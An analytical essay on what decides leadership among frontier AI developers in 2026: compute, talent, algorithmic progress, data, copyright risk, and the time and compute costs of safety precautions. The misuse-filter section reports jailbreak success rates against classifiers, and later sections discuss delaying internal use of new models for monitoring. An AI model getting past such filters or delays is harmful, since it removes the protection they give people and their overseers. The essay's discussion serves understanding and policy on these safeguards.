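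The 10²⁶ figure has limits as evidence. It covers only "most" models, so the largest may have used more, as Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, as the Chinese outlet IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), but has no access to the rivals' data. Still, McCandlish wants regulators to lower their compute threshold to 10²⁵ operations, which would bring more of Anthropic's models under regulation, so the disclosure isn't simply advertising.

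The final training run also still matters. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. A loss curve can't separate the effect of larger runs from that of better methods, so it is hard to tell whether this finding supports or contradicts Kaplan's claim.

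### What a compute gap costs in time

A simple equation gives a rough idea of how much a shortage of compute slows a developer down. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

speed of software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45.

Labor includes work done by AI as well as by people. Compute and labor are each worth less without the other, since researchers need chips to test their ideas, and without those ideas there is nothing worth running on the chips.

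A company with a tenth of a competitor's compute and the same amount of labor progresses at 0.1^0.45, or about 35%, of the competitor's speed. It would need about 6.6 times as much labor as the competitor to keep up. Real gaps can be smaller. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had about 68% of OpenAI's compute. If both put the same share into R&D and had equal labor, Anthropic would progress at about 84% of OpenAI's speed and fall roughly eight weeks behind over a year.

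A developer that saves three weeks by cutting its safety tests short gains less than half that time. It would have to do this with several models a year to match the effect of an ordinary difference in compute between two leading companies. These estimates depend on exponents that are a modeling choice and that nobody has measured well. Anthropic also caught up with OpenAI despite having less compute, so something else must have made up for the difference.

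The same equation matters in a dispute over how much AI is speeding up its own development. METR, which evaluates AI models and had unusual access to Anthropic, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). By Tadepalli's account, METR attributed 80% of the past year's acceleration to AI itself. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have bought more R&D compute to make use of all that AI labor, and that counting this growth in compute brings AI's share below half. Outsiders can't settle the dispute because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers.

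Large developers may also get more out of the same idea. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design in which only part of a model works on each piece of text. In this example, the design might make a tiny training run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large one 4 times as efficient. A small company that copies such a method gains little until it can afford a large run.

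### Compute holdings against rank

Epoch AI estimated how much compute each developer was using at the end of 2025, counting both owned and rented chips. These estimates can be compared with the capability ranking a year later.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range | Capability in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Roughly level with Anthropic at the top |
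| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Third |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Roughly level with OpenAI at the top |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Below Google |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Below Google |

The three developers with the most compute became the top three in capability. That is some evidence that compute helps decide who leads, but with only five companies this match would happen by chance one time in ten. Several of the ranges overlap, so the order of the first column is also uncertain. Epoch AI is confident that OpenAI had much more compute than Anthropic, but less sure about Google and Meta, which don't disclose how much of their compute goes to their AI labs.

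A lab's rank also affects how much compute it can buy. Anthropic's annual revenue rate rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The company then reportedly doubled its compute spending from about $3 billion in that quarter to $6 billion in the next. By the third quarter it was spending nearly $10 billion, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Customers were drawn by the models, and the company spent their money on chips. A correlation between compute and rank in late 2026 will therefore overstate how much compute contributed to rank.

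Total compute is also an imprecise measure, because a company that serves free chatbots to a billion people may have less left for experiments than a smaller rival. Anthropic proposes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that developers publish how they divide their compute. If they all did, comparisons between them would be much better.

### Companies whose compute and rank seem not to match

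xAI has a reputation for light precautions and for huge data centers. Colossus 1, its site in Memphis, was the largest AI data center in the world when it launched in August 2024. Grok 4 was the largest training run that Epoch AI knew of. Yet on November 10, 2026, Elon Musk admitted that Grok 4.8, which xAI had not yet released, was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, as International Business Times UK reported in *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). Musk predicted that Grok 5 would pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months.

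xAI's case shows that a giant data center and few precautions aren't enough to lead. It is weaker evidence against the importance of compute than it looks, because despite its record-breaking site, xAI had only about a third of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 and the least of the five companies. Its place is roughly where compute alone would put it. It also seems to have used that compute poorly. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) judges that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size. The case also doesn't show how much taking few precautions helped xAI, because nobody knows whether it would be further behind if it had taken more.

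In 2026 xAI agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of its successor, Colossus 2, to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. It also rents capacity to Google. xAI was hardly retreating from AI, since it was planning a large expansion of Colossus 2. But the deal moved computing capacity from a company known for light precautions to one with a reputation for caution, because Anthropic had more customers than it could serve. If competition favored carelessness, one would expect capacity to move the other way.

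Google's third place in AI could count against the view that wealth decides who leads, depending on how much of its compute goes to Google DeepMind. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, roughly five million H100-equivalents, and pays for it from a very profitable advertising business. But about half of that compute goes to Google Cloud, which rents much of it to other companies, including Anthropic, and some of the rest runs services such as recommendations. That leaves Google DeepMind with somewhere between one and two and a half million units. At the low end, it would have had less than OpenAI, so its rank would be no surprise, while at the high end it would be doing badly for its resources. The case shows little except that a company can own many chips without giving most of them to the researchers who build frontier models.

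Meta also has a lot of compute but not the lead. It owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI rented, but outside estimates from mid-2025 suggested that roughly half of its compute went to the systems that choose posts and advertisements for its users. Its serious push for the frontier, which included an expensive hiring campaign, began only in the second half of 2025. That Meta's spending hasn't bought it the lead in about a year is some evidence against the idea that money works quickly, but it doesn't show much about whether the spending will work within three years.

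Chinese developers test the importance of compute from the other end. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. OpenAI's compute grows about fourfold a year, and at that rate a company with a tenth of the leader's compute is where the leader was about 20 months ago. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trails by about three months. (Moonshot may well have more compute than MiniMax or Z.ai, so the two figures don't match up exactly.)

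Epoch AI considers three ways in which a company short of chips could catch up with the leaders: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the outputs of the leaders' models. It doubts that inventing favors the poorer company, since richer ones can run more experiments and pay researchers more. Leaders can copy followers too. Training on rivals' outputs probably helps the follower, by a factor of several but less than ten. Epoch AI therefore concludes that compute is the biggest factor in determining which companies can compete at the frontier.

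That seems right to me as a claim about leading but too strong as a claim about staying close.

A follower learns from the leader which methods work and skips many failed experiments, so it can be only months behind with far less compute. Overtaking the leader is harder because it requires experiments that nobody has done yet. If some Chinese models have fewer guardrails, that hasn't been enough for their developers to overtake richer rivals.

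### Betting on compute before the revenue exists

Developers have to sign contracts for compute before they know how many customers they will have. Suppose a company has $20 billion in annual sales, expects $60 billion next year, and commits to $45 billion of compute. If sales reach only $30 billion, it is $15 billion short before paying salaries. If it commits to only $20 billion of compute and demand does reach $60 billion, it has to turn many customers away and has fewer chips for experiments.

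Anthropic and OpenAI argued in public about how far compute and capital decide who leads. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that some players "pull the risk dial too far", and in February 2026 that some companies seemed not to understand the risks they were taking. OpenAI answered in an April memo to investors with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame". According to Key Context's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, the memo put Anthropic's data center capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, against 1.9 for OpenAI, and described compute as "now a product constraint". Key Context sided with OpenAI and noted that Claude often went down under heavy demand. Investors at the time leaned the other way. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI's heavy spending had reduced demand for its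 shares.

Both sides were partly right. Anthropic's cloud bill was just over 40% of OpenAI's in both 2024 and 2025, yet it still reached the top of the capability ranking. But it did run short of compute. The Colossus deal alone could cost more per year than Anthropic's total compute spending in 2025, and Epoch AI suspects that the price included a large premium for getting the chips quickly.

Anthropic has since become one of the boldest spenders. A securities filing of November 2, 2026 disclosed about $895 billion in future commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Revenue in that quarter was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of sales at that rate. They stretch over several years, and the company is counting on sales to keep growing fast. Anthropic made an operating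 loss of $567 million in the quarter, after a profit in the one before, and mainly blamed expensive short-term compute contracts. (The net loss was far larger, $23.3 billion, but most of it was an accounting charge on convertible notes.)

Three days after the filing, the tech-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% in a day and ended about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Reuters attributed the fall partly to worries about how companies would finance their AI spending and whether it would pay off. A slump like this threatens Anthropic and OpenAI more than Google and Meta, which can pay for a good deal of compute out of advertising profits. Anthropic and OpenAI depend much more on investors and fast-growing sales.

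Blume and Easley's work on markets is a better guide here than the race models. In a shared market, an oversized bet that fails does lasting damage, but a player who bets too little also falls behind. Anthropic's record so far fits a middle course, since it bet less than OpenAI, paid extra to catch up, and never came close to running out of money. But we can't conclude from one history in which demand grew tenfold that the larger bets were safe. If demand had only tripled, Amodei's warning might look right. The fall in share prices will take months to affect anyone's models, because it mainly affects compute that developers have not yet paid for.

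### Whether bold spenders are also careless

In the race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, participants' taste for gambles didn't predict how often they played unsafely. This is weak evidence against the common view that financial risk-taking and carelessness about harm come from the same temperament, though they may in some executives.

Heavy financial commitments could also make even a careful company less careful. A company with large fixed bills needs sales soon, so it loses more by withholding a finished model than a company without debts would. A company close to bankruptcy has little left to lose, much like the weak teams in Armstrong's model, which take the most risk. The effect would be strongest when investors became nervous.

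But money could also make companies safer, because it pays for safety researchers and the compute that testing needs. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, richer companies can afford both more speed and more safety, as long as the industry isn't too crowded.

The companies don't form a clear pattern. xAI combines bold spending with a reputation for light precautions. Anthropic disclosed its $895 billion in commitments at the start of November, and at the end of the month it delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks. OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that developers adopt common limits on pretraining loss and not cross each one until they can monitor their models well enough. Anthropic's case is more informative than OpenAI's because delaying a model is a much bigger sacrifice than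 proposing limits. But four or five companies, each with its own history, are too few to establish whether the two kinds of risk-taking go together.

Anthropic's delay probably also cost less than the size of its commitments suggests. Chips that aren't pretraining a new model can run experiments or serve customers, and Anthropic had more customers than it could easily serve. Commitments this large put much more pressure on precautions that reduce sales, such as keeping a finished model off the market, because the company needs those sales to pay for the chips.

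## What researchers, methods and data contribute

Anthropic reached the top of the capability ranking with about two thirds of OpenAI's compute, so something other than compute must have helped. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) names better algorithms and better data as other inputs to progress. Researchers produce both, and the companies compete hard for the best researchers.

### How fast methods improve

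Researchers usually express algorithmic progress as a yearly factor. If a training run needed 60 units of compute last year and an equally good one needs 10 this year, methods have become six times as efficient. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) reached a central estimate of sixfold a year in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

They began by placing 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. (Epoch AI uses the same approach for its Capabilities Index.) They then assumed that a model's capability C grows with the logarithm of its training compute F:

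C = k log F + b.

The number k measures how much capability extra compute buys, and b measures the quality of the methods, including the data. Developers usually improve methods and add compute at the same time, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Ho and colleagues therefore estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, since the models in a family share one recipe and differ mainly in training compute. The average k was 0.168. Given that k, b rose by 0.297 a year among the strongest models, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of

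exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

Most of the uncertainty comes from k. The first two Llama families imply yearly gains of fivefold and fourfold, but Llama 3.1 implies twentyfold, for reasons that Ho and colleagues couldn't identify. Their full range runs from onefold (no progress) to fiftyfold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three other estimates, which cluster around threefold to fourfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects published figures from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Its author, Anson Ho, who also led the *Rosetta Stone* study, guesses about tenfold when the later stages of training are included, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold.

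If a year of progress is equivalent to a sixfold increase in training compute, three weeks of progress are equivalent to about 11% more compute (6^(3/52) ≈ 1.11). If the yearly increase is fiftyfold, the figure is about 25%. A developer that saves three weeks by cutting its tests short therefore gains roughly as much as it would from a slightly bigger training run.

Some apparent progress in methods is really growth in compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed innovations from a small model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Earlier work had estimated that efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, but the innovations they tested, together with others from the literature, explained less than 100-fold at small scale. They attribute most of the rest to two changes that help more as training runs grow.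 Developers switched from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which today's language models use, and they found a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. If they are right, progress has favored developers with the most compute. But they ran experiments only up to about 10¹⁸ operations and extrapolated to 10²³, which Epoch AI calls heroic.

Beren Millidge offers a different explanation in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). He argues that most of the progress credited to algorithms comes from better data. Developers used to train on raw web pages. They now filter their text heavily, have models write some of it, and buy data. Millidge estimates that Scale AI and Surge AI, which employ people to write and label training examples, each have revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from big AI companies. Epoch AI thinks both explanations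 are partly true. Under either one, companies can buy some of what counts as better methods.

### How methods leak

Methods leak through papers, products and departing staff, as Arbel and Tokson argue. OpenAI's o1 is one example. Another, from Epoch AI, is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small team of academics came close to reproducing it within seven months, despite having limited information about it.

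Training on a rival's outputs is faster still. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) were enough to transfer much of the reasoning ability of DeepSeek's R1 to smaller models, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. The copies are somewhat worse. The best of the smaller models scored 62.1% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, compared with 71.5% for R1. A leader can also protect itself by keeping its strongest model private.

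Leakage changes what a developer gains by rushing. Suppose a company skips three weeks of testing to release a model early, and its rivals need four months to copy it. The rivals also start copying three weeks early, so the company's lead begins sooner but still lasts four months. The three weeks matter more if a rival was about to release something similar anyway, because rushing then lets the company be first.

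Copying doesn't make everyone equal, though. A company that fully understood a new method on the day of its release might still need three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept working. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models of late 2025 were within about 0.2 units of each other, or about four months of progress, on a scale where the frontier moves 0.55 units a year. Their top ten included models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI.

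Companies still have valuable secrets. The evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's report included estimates of its algorithmic progress and details of its bottlenecks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Secret methods could give a company a lead that lasts longer than four months, and outsiders cannot measure it.

### What Meta's money bought

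In 2025, Meta tested how far money can help a company return to the frontier of AI. After Llama 4 disappointed, it paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead its AI work, and began recruiting researchers from rivals. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that June that Meta was offering signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, replied that only a few people in senior roles had such offers. Both had reasons to distort the picture, since Altman was trying to keep staff and Bosworth to hire them. For comparison, Epoch AI puts the pay of a junior research scientist at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek.

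Less than a year after the hiring began, Muse Spark brought Meta close to OpenAI, but Meta still ranks below Google and well short of the lead. Its large stock of chips makes it hard to tell how much the new researchers contributed. Some of the recovery may have come from methods that recruits brought from their old employers. Shengjia Zhao, for example, worked on OpenAI's models before becoming Meta's chief scientist.

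Money doesn't always hold people either. Wired reported in August 2025 that two of Meta's recruits had gone back to OpenAI within a month.

Researchers who leave can also start companies. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because they disagreed with OpenAI about safety. Ilya Sutskever left to found Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines in 2025. Neither newer company is among the leaders at the end of 2026, which suggests that famous founders also need several years and a great deal of compute.

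### Whether caution attracts researchers

If good researchers prefer careful employers, companies that skip precautions will find it harder to recruit them, an effect missing from the race models. Amodei (2026) makes this claim in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Amodei writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom joined because of some responsible practice. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and reports that those companies then become more interested in the practice "almost without fail". Amodei calls this the "Race to the Top", concedes that competition also drives a race to the bottom, and thinks the race to the top is strongest when the careful company leads.

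This is weak evidence because Amodei hears mostly from people who accepted job offers, and new employees have an incentive to give the chief executive a flattering answer. The story also justifies Anthropic's decision to compete at the frontier.

People who gave something up provide better evidence. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly, and refused to sign an exit agreement, risking the OpenAI equity that made up most of the family's wealth. OpenAI later stopped making equity depend on signing. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned that May, complained publicly that safety had come second to products, and joined Anthropic within weeks. Anthropic was then the smaller and poorer company, so Leike was not simply joining the leader. Kokotajlo didn't go to Anthropic, so that case shows only that carelessness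 can drive people away.

In 2025, the venture capital firm SignalFire found that 80% of Anthropic's hires were still there after two years, against 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. It also found that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the other way. SignalFire uses its tracking data to attract start-ups, so it benefits from stories about talent moving to young companies, but that gives it no obvious reason to favor Anthropic over OpenAI.

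Pay, equity and being ahead could also explain the same moves. Equity is the strongest of the three. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $183 billion in September, so an employee who left early would have given up shares that were rising fast. Google DeepMind's retention figure is almost as high as Anthropic's, which suggests that a reputation for caution is only one of the things that keep people. Being ahead explains less about the years before 2026, when OpenAI had far more customers, revenue and fame. It is a strong explanation now, so recent moves to Anthropic are weak evidence that safety attracts people.

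A reputation for caution is perhaps best seen as a job benefit. Some researchers will accept less money to work somewhere they trust, but a rival can hire some of them away by offering enough, as Meta did. Caution would then be an advantage in hiring, and it probably mattered most when Anthropic was small and had less else to offer.

People who worry about the pace of AI work at every large American developer, and the signatories of the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier* include the chief scientists of both OpenAI and Meta. So a worried researcher doesn't necessarily leave for the most careful company. Researchers also move between companies. Of the first twenty signatories listed, at least eight have left OpenAI, and six of those went to Anthropic. One of the six, John Schulman, left Anthropic after about half a year and is now chief scientist of Thinking Machines. These twenty are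 the most famous signatories, not a random sample, and signing required little of them.

Amodei also claims that rivals copy the practices that attract recruits, and the timing of one such practice supports this. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stricter safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities, in September 2023. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, Google DeepMind in May 2024, and Meta and xAI in February 2025. But governments were also pushing for these frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish them, which explains Meta's and xAI's timing at least as well as recruiting does. A written policy is also easy to copy. Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining its next model will be a better test, because a rival that copied it would lose time, but Amodei announced the delay only on November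 30.

### When AI does part of the research

AI does a growing part of AI research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported the company's figures in June 2026, and Anthropic said in an October securities filing that Claude's share of the code was over 90% in September.

Code is only part of research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, considered Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa concluded that AI agents had more than doubled each researcher's output if the code was as good as before, though colleagues at METR disagreed. An equation like Tadepalli's for compute and labor shows why the gain is much smaller than eightfold. If code counts for a third of research, eight times as much code multiplies research output by 8^(1/3), or 2.

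Anthropic has also tried to measure AI's share of its research as a whole. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that the company took about 15,000 tasks from its work records of July 2026 and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how Anthropic's staff carry out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded how much of it AI does. By August Claude led 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February, and at least collaborated in over 90%, but it did none of the work entirely alone. Because a Claude model did the grading, these figures could easily be too high. Still, a somewhat generous grader wouldn't explain such a large rise in six months unless the grader also changed.

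AI's judgment about what to try next has improved more slowly. Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. The Next Web reports that Claude's choice was as good or better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

METR's outside assessment is the best evidence of what researchers, methods and data contribute together. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and concluded that its models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate drops to 1.4 times when they include other developers' models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts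 of training. According to another METR study, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), such abilities are also getting harder to measure.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer from METR's figures that AI already speeds up Anthropic's progress by about 1.7 times, and now expect AI to replace human AI researchers in 2027 unless somebody slows it down. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, replies with data from inside OpenAI and Google. He argues that forecasts extrapolated from benchmarks overstate the length of the tasks AI can reliably finish in real work, by a factor of 33 at OpenAI and 41 at Google.

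If AI takes over the research, advantage should shift from people to compute. In the equation from Tadepalli's analysis, a company with a tenth of a rival's compute moves at 35% of the rival's speed if their labor is equal. But if all the labor came from AI running on the company's own chips, a tenth of the compute would also mean a tenth of the labor, and the company would move at 10% of the rival's speed. In that case, with the compute it had at the end of 2025, Anthropic would fall about 17 weeks behind OpenAI over a year instead of eight.

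That hasn't happened yet, and people still limit the pace. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. While that lasts, the best researchers may become more valuable, since each directs far more work than before.

A company with the strongest model can also use it in its own research before anyone else can. Epoch AI expects this to widen the gap between companies even if their shares of compute stay the same. This comes close to the exception Arbel and Tokson allow, and it is where haste could help a company most, since a rival can't imitate the outputs of a model it has never seen. Precautions that delay the use of a new model in the company's own research would then set the company back more than they do today.

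### Books, lawsuits and a risk that nearly everyone took

Collecting training data is the industry's clearest case of legal risk-taking. Books are among the best sources of text for language models, and Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated books from online libraries. It later spent millions of dollars buying printed books and scanning them, which shows that a legal route existed, though it was slower and more expensive.

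Authors sued Anthropic, and in June 2025 the federal judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on books was fair use, meaning it needed no permission. He ruled that scanning books Anthropic had bought was also fair use, but keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Facing a trial over that library, Anthropic agreed in September to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books.

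The penalty equaled about three and a half months of sales at the rate Anthropic reported in August 2025, but eight days at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. For a company growing this fast, a penalty that comes years after the offense is much smaller relative to sales than it would have been at the time, so the legal risk probably paid off in purely financial terms.

Other courts have reached different conclusions. Two days after Alsup's ruling, another federal judge, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta in a similar case, but only because the authors hadn't shown that Meta's models harmed the market for their books. In November 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had memorized song lyrics. The same month, a London court held that Stability AI's image model was not itself an infringing copy of the pictures it was trained on.

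Nearly every major developer appears to have taken this risk, so it can't explain why Anthropic now ranks above Meta. Meta had also downloaded pirated books, as its own case showed. In December 2025 the journalist John Carreyrou and other writers sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity over the same practice. Those claims are only allegations, but the defendants include all five of the large American developers whose compute Epoch AI compared.

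It might still have separated these companies from developers who stayed out. The best test so far is the Common Pile, eight terabytes of openly licensed or out-of-copyright text that the nonprofit EleutherAI and its partners released in June 2025. Small models that they trained on it did about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which date from 2023. It is unknown whether such text would be enough for frontier models, because training them takes far more text than the Common Pile contains.

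The company that paid the most over its use of pirated books also has the strongest reputation for caution about what its models might do. Developers' copyright behavior in 2022 would have been a poor predictor of which one would later delay a model for safety.

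## What precautions cost in time, compute and product quality

The safety tax is the delay, extra compute or loss of product quality that a precaution causes its developer. Anthropic and OpenAI are nearly level, so a small delay could change which of them leads. If precautions delay a developer by months, the less careful of the two should pull ahead, but if the delay is only days, compute, researchers and methods will matter more.

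Testing a model before release takes time. Misuse filters use compute and sometimes block harmless requests. Selling a model only to a few trusted customers reduces sales. Delaying a training run, or waiting to use a new model in the company's own research, slows work on the next model. Safety research takes staff and chips away from improving capabilities. Less careful developers also test their models and filter requests to some extent, so these burdens affect who leads only where they differ between companies.

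### Testing and holding models back

OpenAI spent about six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that some testers had only days to evaluate OpenAI's newer models.

A long test doesn't have to delay the next model by the same amount, because other teams can keep working. Developers can also test early versions while training continues. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes requiring companies to test each version of a new model for at least 10 days, and perhaps eventually 90, before using it internally for anything else. Companies could keep training the model in the meantime.

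Holding a finished model back from customers is a larger sacrifice. Anthropic first had Mythos, its most powerful class of models, in February 2026, but didn't make it generally available until June, when stronger safeguards against cyberattacks were ready. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defense could use it. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result (Constantin 2026, *I take responsibility*). He was answering a critic and had a reason to make the loss sound large. But Anthropic also said that month that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws. That was eight months after Anthropic first had Mythos, so the four-month delay used up about half of the lead, at least in this skill.

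The lost sales were probably smaller than this suggests. Anthropic's annual revenue rate more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, when most customers couldn't buy Mythos, and the company was short of chips to serve the customers it had. A company that restricts sales can still use the model in its own research, and its rivals have less to copy. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about countries, arguing that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill and weaker methods to steal.

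On November 30 Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safeguards could catch up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Its existing models stay on sale, so the pause will cost little until a rival releases a model that customers clearly prefer.

### Misuse filters

In early 2025 Anthropic described its Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that read requests and answers and block dangerous ones, such as instructions for making chemical weapons. An early prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed too much compute to be practical. In Anthropic's tests, an improved version cut the success rate of jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help) from 86% to 4.4%. It raised the compute needed to serve customers by 23.7% and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary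 requests.

A year later Anthropic published a design that uses less compute. A simple filter screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a more compute-intensive filter. The design increased compute use by about 1% and refused about 0.05% of ordinary requests.

For a company that uses half its compute to serve customers, as OpenAI did in 2025, the older filters would use about a tenth of its compute and the newer ones about half a percent. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) allots 4% of a hypothetical company's compute to filters and 19% to serving customers. That ratio is close to Anthropic's 2025 overhead and is probably too high for a company that has adopted the newer design, though a company may need several filters for different dangers.

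An average refusal rate also doesn't show which users are refused. Amodei says Anthropic's biology safeguards are strict enough that biologists joke about them, and that rivals sometimes use this as a selling point for their own models. A law firm would hardly notice these filters, but a drug company might well choose another supplier. So filters use little compute and reduce sales mainly in biology and cybersecurity, where models are most dangerous.

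### Staff and chips for safety research

Larsen and Dean's example budget gives 64% of compute to capability research and 4% to other research, which would include most safety work. Suppose a careless company moved both that 4% and the 4% for filters into capability research, raising its share to 72%. In the equation from Tadepalli's analysis, the speed of progress grows with research compute to the power of 0.45. The careful company would then progress at (64/72)^0.45, or about 95%, of the careless one's speed and fall about 19 days behind over a year.

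Anthropic has also moved more than 100 technical employees from its pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running models) teams to safety work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). If those teams had about 1,000 people, which is a guess, the move would cut their labor by a tenth. In the same equation, where labor has an exponent of 0.55, research would slow by nearly 6%, or about 20 days over a year. The slowdown is probably smaller, because AI already does part of the labor.

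### Delaying a training run by six weeks

In the same November 30 essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks, to improve alignment and the security that protects the model's parameters from theft. No incident prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Amodei may extend it if progress by January isn't good enough, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

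The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, used its model of AI progress to estimate how far the delay sets back the arrival of dangerous capabilities. Its median estimate is only two to three days, though *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) warns that this is probably slightly too low.

A six-week delay to a training run can set a company back by only three days, because research continues while the run waits. If methods improve sixfold a year, the central estimate in the 2025 *Rosetta Stone* study by Ho and colleagues, six more weeks of research make a run about 23% more efficient. At the threefold rate in some other estimates, the gain is about 14%. Anthropic will probably also have more chips in January than it had in November, so the later model should be better than one started in November. annawang calls this effect an "algorithmic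 overhang". It means that delaying training does little to slow AI down, but also that the precaution does little to set back the company that takes it.

Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose about 8% in early trading on the day of Amodei's announcements, according to a Reuters report cited in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). A single morning's trading is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that shareholders expected the company to lose its place.

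### Waiting before using a new model in research

Anthropic's other new precaution is a waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei also wants a law that makes every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days.

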